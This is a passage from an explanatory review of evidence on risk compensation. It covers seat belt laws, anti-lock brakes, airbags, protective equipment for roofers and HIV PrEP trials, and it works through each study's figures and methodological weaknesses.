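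Primary enforcement laws let police stop a driver for not wearing a seat belt, while secondary enforcement laws let them fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another reason. Cohen and Einav found that primary laws raised belt use by about 22 percentage points and secondary laws by about 11.

They then used the laws as an instrument, a source of variation in belt use that has no other connection with deaths. They asked whether deaths fell when a law raised belt use, rather than whether deaths were lower wherever belt use was higher. This method excludes increases in belt use that happen because the roads have become more dangerous.

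The choice of comparison changes even the sign of the answer. The table gives the approximate change in deaths per mile when belt use rises by 10 per cent (for example from 50 to 55 per cent of people):

| Comparison | Car occupants | Non-occupants |
|---|---|---|
| All states and years together | +1.1% | +1.6% |
| Each state with itself over time | −0.5% | −1.2% |
| Each state over time, using only the belt use that laws explain | −1.3% | −0.4% |

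The apparently strong evidence for the Peltzman effect in the first row disappears once the comparison is within states, which suggests that the pattern came from dangerous states having more belt use. The figure for non-occupants in the last row is not statistically significant. Cohen and Einav concluded that belts save lives and found no significant evidence of compensation.

The method fails if the laws affected deaths in some other way. A state might pass a law because deaths were rising, or might run a general safety campaign at the same time. Cohen and Einav found no sign that earlier trends in deaths predicted when a state passed its law, and they cite a government survey that attributed the timing mostly to legislative politics. They could not directly rule out the effect of campaigns, which would hide compensation if they made people drive more carefully.

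They estimated that each extra percentage point of belt use saves 136 lives a year. Raising national use from 68 to 90 per cent would save about 3,000 lives a year, or about 1,500 under a different form of the equation. The federal road safety agency had forecast 5,536. If that forecast is treated as the expected gain, the offset is between 46 and 73 per cent of it.

Cohen and Einav instead attribute the gap to how belt use was measured. They say the agency's figure was based on belt use among drivers in fatal crashes, whereas the 68 and 90 per cent came from watching ordinary traffic. The observers worked in daylight, midweek, so someone who wears a belt on the way to work but not on the way home from a bar would count as a wearer, although he is much more likely to die on the drive home from the bar.

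### How much the deaths of non-occupants can reveal

A rough calculation shows how large a rise in pedestrian deaths compensation would produce.

Crash tests suggest that wearing a belt cuts a driver's risk of death by about 45 per cent, to 55 per cent of the unbelted risk. Riskier driving would cancel half of that gain if it raised the risk to 77.5 per cent, which means the driver would have to become about 41 per cent more dangerous. A primary law leads about 22 more drivers in every 100 to wear belts. If those 22 became 41 per cent more dangerous to pedestrians as well as to themselves, and nobody else changed, pedestrian deaths would rise by about 9 per cent. If riskier driving cancelled the whole gain, pedestrian deaths would rise by 18 per cent. A secondary law produces half as many new wearers, so the corresponding rises would be 4.5 and 9 per cent.

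Cohen and Einav also estimated the effect of each kind of law on deaths directly. For secondary laws, they found essentially no change in non-occupant deaths, with a margin of about 6 per cent either way. This estimate is good evidence against a full offset but can't rule out a half offset.

For primary laws, one version of Cohen and Einav's equation gave about 9 per cent more non-occupant deaths, with a margin of error from almost nothing to about 18 per cent. A half offset would produce a rise of about 9 per cent. The rise vanished in another version of the equation and did not fit their results for belt use, so Cohen and Einav thought that something other than compensation explained it, though they did not know what. They may be right, but a result that changes with the form of the equation is weak evidence for or against compensation.

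Using pedestrians as a test also has simpler problems. Cohen and Einav had no figures for how many people walked or cycled in each state, or how far. If people walk less, fewer of them die, even if drivers behave the same. Larger vehicles are more dangerous to pedestrians even when people drive them just as carefully. About 35,000 occupants and 5,000 non-occupants died each year nationally during the period, so a 10 per cent fall in occupant deaths would save 3,500 lives, and non-occupant deaths would have to rise by 70 per cent to cancel it. A large offset would therefore have to show up mainly among people in cars, where it is mixed with the protection from the belts.

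### The results with 22 more years of data

In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2022; journal version 2024), Anderson, Liang and Sabia reproduced Cohen and Einav's main results and extended the data to 2019. During the added years, 21 states moved from secondary to primary enforcement.

Over the original period, primary laws cut occupant deaths per mile by 5.4 per cent and secondary laws by 3.3 per cent. Over the longer period, they cut deaths by 9.1 and 3.8 per cent. Anderson and colleagues also used a newer method, which avoids errors that can arise when a law's effect differs between states or changes over time. With this method, they still found a benefit from primary laws, but the benefit from secondary laws was smaller and they could not distinguish it from zero.

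They also followed deaths year by year around each primary law. States showed no unusual trend before adopting one. Occupant deaths fell by about 5 per cent in the year the law took effect, and were 8 to 9 per cent lower four or more years later. This is evidence against compensation that builds slowly and, at least over several years, against risk homeostasis. Faster growth in belt use could still have hidden growing compensation, but Cohen and Einav found that laws raised belt use at once and that it did not drift further.

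Most of the estimates for non-occupants showed no effect. There were exceptions, which Anderson and colleagues report in footnotes:

- Cohen and Einav's puzzling rise under primary laws appeared again in the original years. It was no longer significant with data to 2019.
- When larger states counted for more, a switch from secondary to primary enforcement went with more non-occupant deaths in three of four versions of the analysis.
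- One version using the newer method linked secondary laws to more non-occupant deaths.

Researchers who run many versions of an analysis should expect a few significant results by chance. But the second exception is harder to dismiss, because it recurred and because weighting by population is a reasonable choice. A modest effect on pedestrians in the larger states therefore remains possible.

### Canada

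Canadian provinces adopted belt laws between 1976 and 1987, and all of them allowed primary enforcement. In *An Empirical Test of the Offset Hypothesis*, Sen (2001) used the differences in timing to estimate the offset. The increase in belt use should have cut driver deaths by 29 per cent, but the laws were associated with a fall of only 21 per cent. The offset was therefore (29 − 21)/29, or about 28 per cent of the expected reduction. Sen called this modest evidence of compensation.

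His later work with Brent Mizzen made the answer less certain. Belt use rose from 26 to 91 per cent between 1980 and 1996, and Sen and Mizzen (2002) expected this to reduce occupant deaths by 39 to 46 per cent. A simple regression gave a fall of about 13 per cent, implying that 66 to 71 per cent of the expected reduction was offset. When they used an instrumental variable to account for reverse causation, the fall was 37 per cent and the offset only 5 to 20 per cent. They concluded that there was no significant compensation.

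Their published 2007 article covers the same years and uses the belt laws as its instrument, but its estimated benefit is smaller. A 1 per cent increase in belt use was associated with 0.17 to 0.21 per cent fewer occupant deaths. If that proportion held throughout a rise in belt use from 26 to 91 per cent, deaths would have fallen by about 19 to 23 per cent.

The expected fall in deaths is also open to question. If belts remove 40 to 50 per cent of a wearer's risk and everyone is equally likely to crash, the same rise in belt use should cut deaths by 29 to 37 per cent, not 39 to 46. The 2007 estimate implies an offset of about 20 to about 60 per cent, depending on the forecast used. The 2002 estimate of a 37 per cent fall implies no offset under the lower forecast.

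In Canada, occupant deaths per licensed driver fell by about two thirds between 1980 and 1996, and pedestrian deaths fell by slightly more. Seat belts don't directly protect pedestrians, so other changes must have made the roads much safer for them, or they were walking less. If belted drivers took more risks and killed slightly more pedestrians as a result, the increase would be very hard to detect within such a large fall.

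### Why a disappointing law does not prove compensation

In the newest paper in this debate, *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) emphasise the gap between crash research that credits belts with cutting deaths by 40 to 60 per cent and studies of belt laws, which mostly find reductions of 4 to 9 per cent. They argue that the high figures are biased upwards, partly because crash tests leave out how drivers respond.

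They acknowledge that the two groups of studies measure different things, but the difference matters more than they suggest. The high figures measure how much a belt reduces the risk of death for the person who puts it on. A law that adds 22 wearers in every 100 people cannot cut deaths by 45 per cent, even if every belt works perfectly and no one drives differently.

The expected effect of a law follows from the share of people it persuades. Before the laws, about 30 per cent of Americans wore belts. If a belt removes 45 per cent of the risk, 100 people have the deaths of 86.5 unbelted people (70 + 30 × 0.55). A primary law adds 22 wearers and removes 22 × 0.45 = 9.9 of those, or 11.4 per cent. The same calculation gives 5.7 per cent for a secondary law. Comparing these with Anderson and colleagues' estimates gives an apparent offset for each:

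| Law | Expected fall in occupant deaths | Fall found, 1983–1997 | Apparent offset | Fall found, 1983–2019 | Apparent offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 11.4% | 5.4% | 53% | 9.1% | 21% |
| Secondary | 5.7% | 3.3% | 42% | 3.8% | 34% |

Most of the difference between 45 per cent and 5 or 9 per cent is now accounted for. The rest is an apparent offset of between a fifth and a half, assuming the laws raised belt use by the same amount over the longer period. The newer method, which showed almost no benefit from secondary laws, would put the apparent offset for those laws near 100 per cent. Compensation and selection could each explain some of the offset.

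Cautious people are more likely to obey a belt law, so the drivers who remain unbelted tend to be the ones most likely to crash. Suppose the 48 people in every 100 who ignore a primary law are twice as likely as everyone else to have a serious crash. The law removes the same 9.9 units of risk among the 22 who start wearing belts because of it, but the 48 make the total risk much larger. Deaths therefore fall by 7.4 per cent instead of the 11.4 per cent expected if everyone were equally likely to crash. An engineer who expected 11.4 per cent would conclude that riskier driving had offset 36 per cent of the benefit, even though nobody had changed how they drive.

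If this explanation is right, later increases in belt use should save more lives than earlier ones, because they finally reach the dangerous drivers. Cohen and Einav looked for this pattern and did not find it, but their data had few states with very high belt use, so the test was not strong.

In a more recent comparison, Maheshri and Winston note that American belt use rose from about 70 per cent in 2000 to 92 per cent in 2023, while road deaths fell by only about 2 per cent. If belts remove 45 per cent of the risk of death, occupant deaths should have fallen by about 14 per cent. They say it is hard to identify other changes large enough to explain the difference, but their comparison doesn't adjust for any. Americans acquired smartphones and larger vehicles over the same years, and the count of all road deaths includes pedestrians and depends on how far people drive.

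### What totals leave out

Maheshri and Winston think state totals are the most credible of the usual sources on belts, because they include all the journeys without a crash. But researchers usually can't tell from such totals which drivers account for a change. The number of deaths could be the same whether a law made teenagers drive faster and didn't affect anyone else, or made everyone very slightly less careful.

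Cohen and Einav, and Anderson and colleagues, measured deaths per mile, so their estimates leave out any deaths that result from people driving more. Occupant deaths also combine belt wearers with the people in cars they hit. A belted driver who takes more risks may survive a collision that kills someone in the other car, and the statistics count both as occupants.

Finding out whether a person drives differently with a belt on requires watching the same driver with and without one.

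## Experiments and records of individual drivers, cyclists and workers

*Driving Safety and Safety Engineering* (Streff, 1986) tested whether people drive a go-kart faster with a seat belt on. Streff, a doctoral student at Virginia Tech, had 56 psychology students drive two sets of 15 laps around an oval clay track. He randomly assigned them to four equal groups: one wore the belt throughout, one never wore it, one put it on for the second set, and one took it off for the second set. He told them it was not a contest and asked them to drive quickly but at a speed that felt comfortable.

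### The same driver with and without a belt

In the first set, students with belts drove no faster than students without them. They also felt only slightly safer, at 5.7 compared with 5.2 on a seven-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance.

Practice made nearly everyone faster in the second set, but the students who had just put on a belt improved the most. Streff's figures imply that they cut their lap times by about four percentage points more than students who wore the belt throughout, a statistically significant difference. *An Experimental Test of Risk Compensation*, which he published with his supervisor, E. Scott Geller, in 1988, reported that comparisons between groups did not support the theory, but some comparisons of the same person across the two sets did.

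Streff's explanation was that people respond to a belt when they have just switched between driving with and without one, because they notice the difference. People who have only driven with a belt, or only without one, have nothing to compare it with, so it doesn't make them feel safer. If he is right, studies that compare wearers with non-wearers will miss compensation even where it exists.

A simpler explanation for the disagreement is that the two comparisons differ in precision. Lap times varied by about 10 per cent between students, so a comparison of 28 students with 28 others has a margin of error of about 5 per cent either way and could easily miss an effect of 4 per cent. Comparing each student with himself removes most of that variation, so it can detect a smaller effect.

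The comparison within persons has problems of its own, however:

- Students who put the belt on had driven their first laps without one, so the natural comparison is with students who stayed unbelted. Those students cut their lap times by about 7 per cent, and the difference between the two groups was not significant.
- The students who later put on a belt were slower than the other groups in the first set, before the belt could have had any effect. They had more room to improve. Streff compared percentage changes to allow for this, but a group that starts slowly by chance will tend to catch up in percentage terms too.
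- Students who took the belt off felt clearly less safe, but they didn't slow down. They also improved by about 7 per cent, the same as students who never wore one.

Streff suggested that the last group saw no need for more care after 15 laps without trouble, or did not believe a university would put them in real danger. Either explanation could be true, but the theory predicted a response in both directions, and he found a response in at most one.

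Road safety researchers often assume that deaths rise with about the fourth power of speed. If the four points are real and belted drivers go 4 per cent faster on ordinary roads, that assumption would make them 17 per cent more likely to die. A belt that would otherwise cut the risk of death by 45 per cent would then cut it by about 36 per cent. The faster driving would offset roughly a fifth of the belt's benefit, far less than the full offset that Peltzman reported.

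Streff doubted the effect was strong enough to show up on real roads. The bumpy track kept the belt locked, so students could feel it holding them in the seat, whereas a car's belt stays loose until the car brakes sharply or crashes. Two thirds of the students said they went fast because it was fun or exciting, but most people don't drive to work for those reasons. He had also timed each student's ten-minute drive to the track, and those who drove faster on the road were no faster than the others in the go-kart.

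The experiment also did not measure harm. The students strayed from the marked path in the corner only 28 times in 1,680 laps, too few to show whether belts made them careless.

Streff proposed a version of the experiment in which drivers would earn more money the faster they went and pay a fine for leaving the path. The experimenter would then fit tyres with better grip. If risk homeostasis is correct, drivers should speed up until they make as many mistakes as before. Motor racing has similar incentives, but the students who drove the go-karts had little reason beyond enjoyment to trade safety for speed.

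### New belt wearers on the road

People who start wearing belts because of a law may already drive differently from habitual wearers. *Seat Belt Usage and Risk Taking in Driving Behavior* (1980) used observations on a Detroit freeway to compare how closely drivers with and without belts followed the car ahead. Drivers without belts followed more closely, and more of them left a gap of a second or less. This is probably because careful people are more likely to wear belts, rather than because belts make people careful.

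Wiel Janssen, at the Dutch research institute TNO, avoided this problem by putting belts on people who did not normally wear them. He wanted to know why the Dutch belt law had reduced deaths by less than expected. In *Seat Belt Wearing and Driving Behaviour* (Janssen, 1994), non-wearers drove an instrumented car along a motorway twice, once with a belt and once without, while habitual wearers always drove with one. Both groups then made a double lane change and braked in front of a fixed obstacle.

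In Janssen's experiment, drivers who did not normally wear a seat belt drove faster when they had to wear one, according to a review by the Flemish road safety centre Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006). Janssen tested the drivers again a year later, and those who had started wearing belts still showed signs of adaptation, driving faster and tending to follow other cars more closely. He attributed the change to the feeling of safety that a belt gives, in *Automobilist met gordel voelt zich veilig en rijdt onveiliger* (Emous, 1990), an article in TNO's magazine.

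Janssen's study is better evidence than the go-kart experiment because it used a real road and the relevant drivers. The follow-up also makes it less likely that the effect was only a brief reaction to something new. If Streff's contrast explanation were right, the effect should fade as people forget what driving without a belt felt like. But drivers in an instrumented car know that someone is measuring them, and faster driving does not necessarily lead to more injuries. Streff also cites a series of 1985 comparisons by Brian O'Neill and colleagues, which found no compensation for belts in speed, following distance or other behaviour.

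Researchers have used British casualty records to look for harm to other people. The 1983 seat belt law exempted some vehicles, so they could compare the pedestrians and cyclists hit by exempt vehicles with those hit by vehicles under the law. John Adams found that vehicles under the law were involved in a larger share of the fatal crashes afterwards. Shannon and Szatmari adjusted his figures for road type and the victim's age, which made no difference, and then for the distance each kind of vehicle travelled, which removed part of the increase. Dulisse re-examined both analyses in 1997. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid reports that he thought they had underestimated the effect by including irrelevant cases, and that he put the increase in injured pedestrians and cyclists at 7 to 13 per cent.

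That range implies a moderate offset. If the law persuaded 50 more drivers in every 100 to wear belts, and only those drivers changed their driving, they would have become 14 to 26 per cent more dangerous. If the danger to themselves rose by the same amount, they would have lost between a sixth and a third of the belt's protection. The comparison is reliable only if the exempt vehicles are a good guide to what would have happened to the others without the law, and the disagreement over mileage shows how much the estimate can change.

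### Anti-lock brakes on test tracks and public roads

Anti-lock brakes, or ABS, stop a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer. On test tracks they shorten stops on most surfaces, though not on loose gravel. They should be a good test of risk compensation, because drivers can feel them working and use up the benefit by going faster or following more closely.

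The American road safety agency, NHTSA, studied antilock brakes (ABS) after crash statistics showed much smaller benefits than it had expected. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2002) describes an earlier closed-course experiment by Smiley and Rochford with 80 drivers. Half drove with ABS, after the experimenters had explained its benefits, and half drove with ordinary brakes. Half of the ABS group also practised emergency stops, as did some of the drivers with ordinary brakes. The drivers with ABS who had practised went faster than the others on both wet and dry surfaces.

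That design can't separate the effect of the brakes from the effect of explaining them. Someone who has just heard how good the brakes are, and has no other traffic to worry about, may want to try them out. The experiment shows that people can adapt to ABS when they know about it and trust it. But in a national telephone survey for NHTSA, 65 per cent of people who drove cars with ABS had received no instruction on its benefits before using the car, and 18 per cent of all drivers didn't know whether their car had it. Still, some ABS owners said that it allowed them to follow other cars more closely.

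To observe ordinary driving, Mazzae and colleagues lent identical cars to 12 commuters for two months, with the anti-lock braking system (ABS) working in one month and disabled in the other. They told the drivers that the study was testing data-recording equipment, and when the ABS was disabled, they removed or covered every logo and warning light that mentioned it. They found no significant difference in speed, acceleration, steering, distance from the car ahead, lane changes or passing.

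They did find differences between drivers aged 18 to 25 and drivers aged 40 to 60, and took this as a sign that their method worked. But the gap between young and middle-aged drivers may be much larger than any effect of brakes, so the method could detect that gap and still miss an effect of brakes. Twelve people is a small sample even when each is compared with himself. The drivers also spent most of their time commuting on fast roads, where hard braking is rare, and some may never have noticed which brakes they had. If perception drives the response, those drivers would not be expected to respond.

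NHTSA also ran a much larger comparison in Ohio. Researchers measured the speed of passing cars with a laser and used their number plates to look up which had ABS. The cars with ABS were slightly faster at every site, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even a significant difference would not have shown that ABS made people drive faster, because the cars with ABS may have had different kinds of owners.

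### Taxi drivers in Munich and Oslo

Serious accidents are so rare that most experiments are too small to detect a change in their rate. Suppose one driver in 1,000 has a serious injury each year. In a year-long trial with 10,000 drivers in each group, there would be about 10 serious injuries per group, and a difference between 10 and 14 could easily be chance. Studying taxi fleets reduces this problem because each taxi covers a long distance in traffic, so accidents accumulate faster.

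In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl report a direct test of risk homeostasis. They randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs of the same make that were identical except that some had ABS, which was then uncommon. They collected accident records from 1981 to 1983 and observed driving in 1985 and 1986.

The ABS cabs had slightly more accidents than the others, but the difference was not significant. According to Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid, drivers of the ABS cabs went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately, and more often braked very hard. They also caused more "traffic conflicts", in which someone has to act quickly to avoid a collision. In another year of records from the same company, accident rates were again similar, but the ABS cabs had more accidents on slippery roads, where ABS should help most.

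The trial is the strongest evidence in this section for a large offset, because it measured both the change in driving and the absence of the expected benefit, in real traffic over several years. The researchers identified six ways in which drivers had compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how well the brakes worked in some conditions.

Whether the offset was full depends on how much the brakes would have reduced accidents if driving had not changed. If they would have reduced accidents by 10 per cent, an equal accident rate means a 100 per cent offset, but a fall of several per cent could be too small to distinguish from chance variation in one company's records. Taxi drivers are also unusual. They drive all day, so they learn what the brakes can do, and they have more to gain from a quicker trip than a family driving to the supermarket,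 because it can leave time for another fare.

For *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), researchers filmed taxis driving between Oslo and its airport and gave the drivers questionnaires. Taxis with antilock brakes followed the vehicle ahead by 2.2 seconds on average and those without by 2.8 seconds, a difference of about 13 metres at 80 kilometres an hour.

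The Oslo figures are consistent with the Munich trial's findings on behaviour, but the Oslo researchers did not assign the brakes at random. It is also unclear how dangerous the shorter gap was. A driver who really can stop more safely may follow more closely without increasing the risk, and a gap of 2.2 seconds is much longer than the one-second gaps recorded in Detroit.

### What crash records say about the same brakes

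Crash records cover many more cars than the taxi studies do. The table gives results from three analyses of these records. Mazzae and colleagues summarise Kahane's analysis, among others. Leonard Evans and Gerrish studied two-vehicle crashes in five American states, and Farmer and colleagues compared fatal crashes in General Motors cars before and after ABS became standard.

| Type of crash | Change with ABS | Analysis |
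|---|---|---|
| Fatal crash with another vehicle, wet road | −24% | Kahane |
| Fatal crash in which a single car leaves the road | +28% | Kahane |
| Hitting the car ahead, wet road | −32% | Evans and Gerrish |
| Being hit from behind, wet road | +30% | Evans and Gerrish |
| Hitting a moving car ahead, dry road | +23% | Evans and Gerrish |
| Crash fatal to someone in the ABS car | +24% | Farmer and colleagues |

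Some of these figures don't reflect a change in the ABS driver's caution, although at first sight they resemble risk compensation, with each gain cancelled by a loss. A car that stops quickly on a wet road is more likely to be hit by a car behind that can't. Those collisions reduce the benefit to society, but they would occur even if nobody had changed how they drove.

The increase on dry roads is better evidence. ABS makes the least difference there, so if drivers with ABS hit more cars ahead of them, they were probably driving faster or following more closely. But the margin of error is wide, at 15 percentage points either way, and the kind of person who bought the car could also explain some of the increase.

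Farmer and colleagues found that cars with antilock brakes were involved in fewer crashes that killed pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles. They suggested that drivers had steered around obstacles while braking. Peltzman's theory predicted more of these crashes with devices that protect people in a crash, but antilock brakes help a driver avoid hitting anyone. The researchers also thought that riskier driving might explain the extra deaths in the cars with antilock brakes, many of them in rollovers and crashes off the road.

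Drivers may also have gained little from ABS because they didn't use the brakes properly. In another NHTSA experiment, researchers pushed a Styrofoam car into the path of unsuspecting drivers on a dry test track. Sixty-nine per cent did not press the pedal hard enough to activate ABS or, with ordinary brakes, to lock the wheels. On a wet track 97 per cent activated it, and ABS significantly reduced crashes. In the telephone survey, people often misunderstood the pedal feedback when ABS was working, which might lead some to lift their foot.

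TRL, a British transport research laboratory, reported an increase in accidents among older men and women driving cars with ABS, even when they understood the system. It suggested, among other things, that younger men may be physically better able to use ABS. Pressing the brake pedal too weakly would also increase accidents, but it isn't risk compensation.

The timing also counts against compensation as the main explanation. An NHTSA analysis published in 2000 found that ABS was helping in most types of crash, including those in which cars ran off the road. Among fatal crashes, significant harm remained only in rollovers of light trucks and vans. If drivers had adapted by taking more risks, the harm should have lasted, or grown as more people learned what the brakes could do. Its near disappearance suggests that better equipment, different buyers or drivers' greater familiarity with ABS explains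 much of the change.

The behavioural evidence from taxis is still compatible with the later crash statistics, because professional drivers with much to gain from speed may have offset most of the benefit while ordinary drivers changed their driving very little.

### Airbags and the people who buy them

Insurance records from the early 1990s appeared to show that drivers respond to airbags, contrary to what O'Neill and Williams expected. In a study that Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid reviews, Hoffer and Millner (1992) took 21 car models that gained a driver's airbag as standard equipment and compared each model's rate of insurance claims with the average for other cars, before and after the change. Injury claims rose relative to the average for 16 of the models, and claims for physical damage rose for 18.

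The damage claims are more informative than the injury claims. An airbag should reduce injuries in a crash, but it can't reduce the number of crashes, so a rise in damaged cars suggests more dangerous driving or more dangerous drivers. Injury claims count cases regardless of severity. If an airbag saves someone's life but leaves him with a broken wrist, he still makes an injury claim.

Peterson, Hoffer and Millner extended the records to 1993 and allowed for models that had grown larger. Over the whole period, airbags went with more injury claims. Taken year by year, the result was less regular:

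- From 1989 to 1990, and again from 1991 to 1992, models that gained an airbag had more injury claims.
- From 1990 to 1991, and from 1992 to 1993, the airbag made no difference.

Because these results were inconclusive, the three economists also examined fatal crashes in Virginia in 1993. They found that drivers of cars with airbags had started an unusually large share of the crashes, and that a high proportion of the occupants in single-car crashes had died. They concluded that people drove cars with airbags more aggressively, which cancelled the airbag's protection for the driver and endangered others.

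The Virginia records can't support so strong a conclusion, because they contain only fatal crashes. Suppose airbags save drivers in moderate crashes but fail in the most violent ones. The moderate crashes then drop out of the records, and the remaining ones look more aggressive and deadlier than before, even if everyone drives exactly as they used to.

The problem with the insurance records is selection, which economists call adverse recruitment when a safety feature attracts drivers who expect to need it. If one in ten buyers of a redesigned model is a newcomer who crashes twice as often as the old customers, the model's crash rate rises by 10 per cent with no change in anyone's driving. Selection is still possible when the airbag is standard rather than an optional extra, because buyers can choose the model that has it.

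Selection could also have the opposite effect, if cautious people bought airbags first. The airbag studies show that claims did not fall when expected, but they do not establish why.

### Roofers and delivery drivers

Workers have a practical reason to take more risks when they are protected, since precautions often slow them down. The civil engineers Jesus de la Garza and Sogand Hasanzadeh and the psychologist E. Scott Geller, who had supervised the go-kart experiment, tested this with a roofing job. *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave* (2023) describes how participants fitted asphalt shingles to a real roof with a 27-degree slope, while a virtual-reality display made the roof seem 20 feet above the ground.

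Participants worked under three levels of protection, which included guardrails along the edge and a rope system to stop a fall. With more protection, they stepped closer to the edge, leaned over it and spent more time at risk of falling. Their risk-taking rose by as much as 55 per cent.

That number is the largest increase reported, and it describes behaviour. It says nothing yet about injuries. If the danger of a serious fall rises in proportion to risk-taking, the formula that Kahn and colleagues used for circumcision gives these results:

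| Danger removed by the equipment | Danger left after 55% more risk-taking | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 124% of the original | 220% |
| 35% | 101% | 102% |
| 60% | 62% | 37% |
| 90% | 15.5% | 6% |

Equipment that removes less than about 35 per cent of the danger would make the roofers worse off. A working guardrail and rope should remove far more than that. Standing near the edge may also be the sensible way to do the job once a rope is there to catch a fall. It becomes a mistake if the worker forgets to attach the rope, or carries the habit to a roof without one.

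De la Garza and colleagues say the participants had a "false sense of invulnerability" and explain the result with Wilde's thermostat. Their experiment shows that people took more risk when they had more protection, which any version of risk compensation theory predicts. It doesn't fully support either claim, because the researchers would need to know how much danger remained to show that the feeling was false or that people were restoring a fixed level of risk.

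The participants knew they could not fall 20 feet in the experiment. They may have been bolder at every level of protection than they would be on a real roof, so it is hard to say whether the 55 per cent is too high or too low. The driving simulation by Hoyes and colleagues has the same weakness, because drivers in a simulator have no injuries to fear. They found that people more than made up for a change in danger on some measures of driving, and they argued that compensation is more complete when people have ways to adjust, of which a simulator offers many.

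Short tasks like these are most useful for finding out which features of a safety measure people respond to, because the experimenter can change one feature and hold the rest constant. They are much less useful for estimating how much of the measure's benefit is offset by changes in behaviour. That estimate requires knowing how both the equipment and the behaviour affect real injuries, and neither effect can be determined from a percentage change in speed, distance or time near an edge.

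Geller and a colleague also found a case in which one safe habit seemed to encourage others. Pizza delivery drivers at one shop helped set a goal of stopping completely at 80 per cent or more of junctions, while managers at another shop imposed the same goal on their drivers. Both groups met it. The drivers who had helped set the goal also began to use their indicators and seat belts more often, although nobody had asked them to.

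De la Garza and colleagues conclude that people compensate less when they feel that a precaution is their own choice. The study compared only two shops, so any other difference between them could have produced the result. The drivers had also agreed to behave more carefully, which is different from receiving equipment that makes carelessness less dangerous. People who bought cars with airbags also had a choice, and their injury claims went up in two of the four yearly comparisons.

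## Randomised trials of HIV prevention

Unlike most of the driving experiments, trials of HIV prevention can measure both riskier behaviour and the harm it causes. In some groups, HIV is common enough that researchers can observe a useful number of new infections by following a few hundred people for a year. They can also test participants for syphilis and other infections that PrEP does not prevent, so they don't have to rely only on what participants report about condom use.

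Most PrEP trials, however, gave some participants a placebo and told nobody who had the real drug. This design works well for testing a drug's effects but poorly for studying how people behave when they feel protected.

### Why a placebo hides compensation

People compensate for the protection they think they have. In a blinded trial, neither group knows whether its pills contain the drug, so any change in behaviour should be about the same in both and cancel out when the groups are compared. McCormack, Dunn and colleagues (2016), in *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)*, note that this was one reason for using a placebo.

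Suppose 10 in every 100 people would normally catch HIV in a year, and a drug removes 60 per cent of the risk. Suppose also that everyone in a trial of the drug takes more risks because they hope they are protected, and that this raises their chance of infection by 30 per cent. The placebo group then has 13 infections per 100 people and the drug group has 5.2. The researchers correctly report that the drug removes 60 per cent of the risk, but the people taking it have only 48 per cent fewer infections than they would have had outside the trial. Changed behaviour has offset a fifth of the benefit, and comparing the groups cannot detect this because the change affected both equally.

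Blinded participants also have less reason to compensate than patients who get the same pills from a doctor, because they don't know whether their own pill is real and usually don't know whether the drug works. The drug and placebo groups both receive condoms and advice on safer sex, which should make them more careful. O Murchu, Marshall and colleagues (2022), in *Oral pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) to prevent HIV*, a review of 15 trials, conclude that placebo trials can show how this support affects behaviour over time, but not how PrEP affects it.

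### What participants thought they were taking

One way around the problem is to compare people by the pill they believe they have. Marcus, Glidden and colleagues (2013), in *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial*, did this with 2,499 men and transgender women who have sex with men, at 11 sites in six countries. The iPrEx researchers had randomly assigned them daily PrEP or a placebo. After 12 weeks, 25 per cent of those who answered thought they had the drug, 10 per cent thought the placebo, and 65 per cent said they didn't know. Their guesses had little to do with which pill they had been given.

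Marcus and colleagues found no sign that believing in the drug made people less careful:

- Some participants had reported no receptive anal sex without a condom when they joined. Those who thought they had the drug were 0.9 times as likely to report it later as those who thought they had the placebo, with a range from 0.6 to 1.4.
- When people stopped taking the pills, those who thought they had been on the drug were no more likely than the others to become more careful.
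- New cases of syphilis were about as common whichever pill people thought they had.

People who thought they had the drug had more partners, but this was already true before they took any pills. They reported an average of 12.8 receptive partners in the three months before the trial, compared with 7.7 among people who thought they had the placebo. Researchers who started recording behaviour only after the first pill could easily have mistaken this difference for risk compensation. Marcus and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may have led to the belief, because people who take more risks have more reason to reassure themselves that they are getting the drug.

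Their most direct test used HIV infections in the placebo group alone. A placebo gives no protection, so if feeling protected made people take more risks, those who thought they had the drug should have caught HIV more often. Their infection rate was 0.8 times that of people who thought they had the placebo, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 1.8. Across the whole trial, PrEP cut infections by 44 per cent, so a 1.8-fold increase in exposure would bring the risk back to about its original level (0.56 × 1.8 ≈ 1). The test therefore can't rule out that riskier behaviour fully offset PrEP's average benefit. Participants with detectable drug in their blood had 92 per cent less risk, and for them the same increase in exposure would offset only about 7 per cent of the benefit.

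The people most like ordinary PrEP users were those who thought that they had the drug and that it worked well. There were only 177 of them (8 per cent), so the estimates for this group are very imprecise.

In iPrEx as a whole, behaviour became safer. Between the first and third years, new syphilis cases fell from 6.3 to 3.9 per 100 people a year in the drug group and from 5.6 to 3.9 in the placebo group. Monthly counselling may explain some of this. Marcus and colleagues also point out that people who join a trial during an unusually risky period of their lives tend to become more careful anyway.

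### When participants learn that the drug is real

Researchers can also compare the same people before and after they find out what they are taking. The Partners PrEP trial involved 4,747 couples in Kenya and Uganda in which one partner had HIV and was not yet on treatment. The combined PrEP pill cut infections among the other partners by 75 per cent, and the trial then continued without a placebo, so researchers could make this comparison.

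In 2013, Mugwanya and colleagues compared what participants reported before and after this unblinding. Unprotected sex with the partner who had HIV did not increase, while unprotected sex with other people rose slightly. This design avoids the selection problem in iPrEx. But the participants had already received a lot of counselling, and anything else that changed around the same time could have affected the result.

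Other changes in behaviour can be much larger than the one researchers are looking for. *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation Following PrEP Initiation* describes 1,013 people in similar couples who started PrEP in an open-label study, in which participants know what they are taking. The share of couples having sex without a condom fell from 65 to 32 per cent within a month. The pills themselves are unlikely to have made people use condoms. Support from the clinic probably explains much of the fall, and some people may have overstated their condom use to please interviewers. Either could hide a rise of several percentage points in sex without a condom caused by PrEP.

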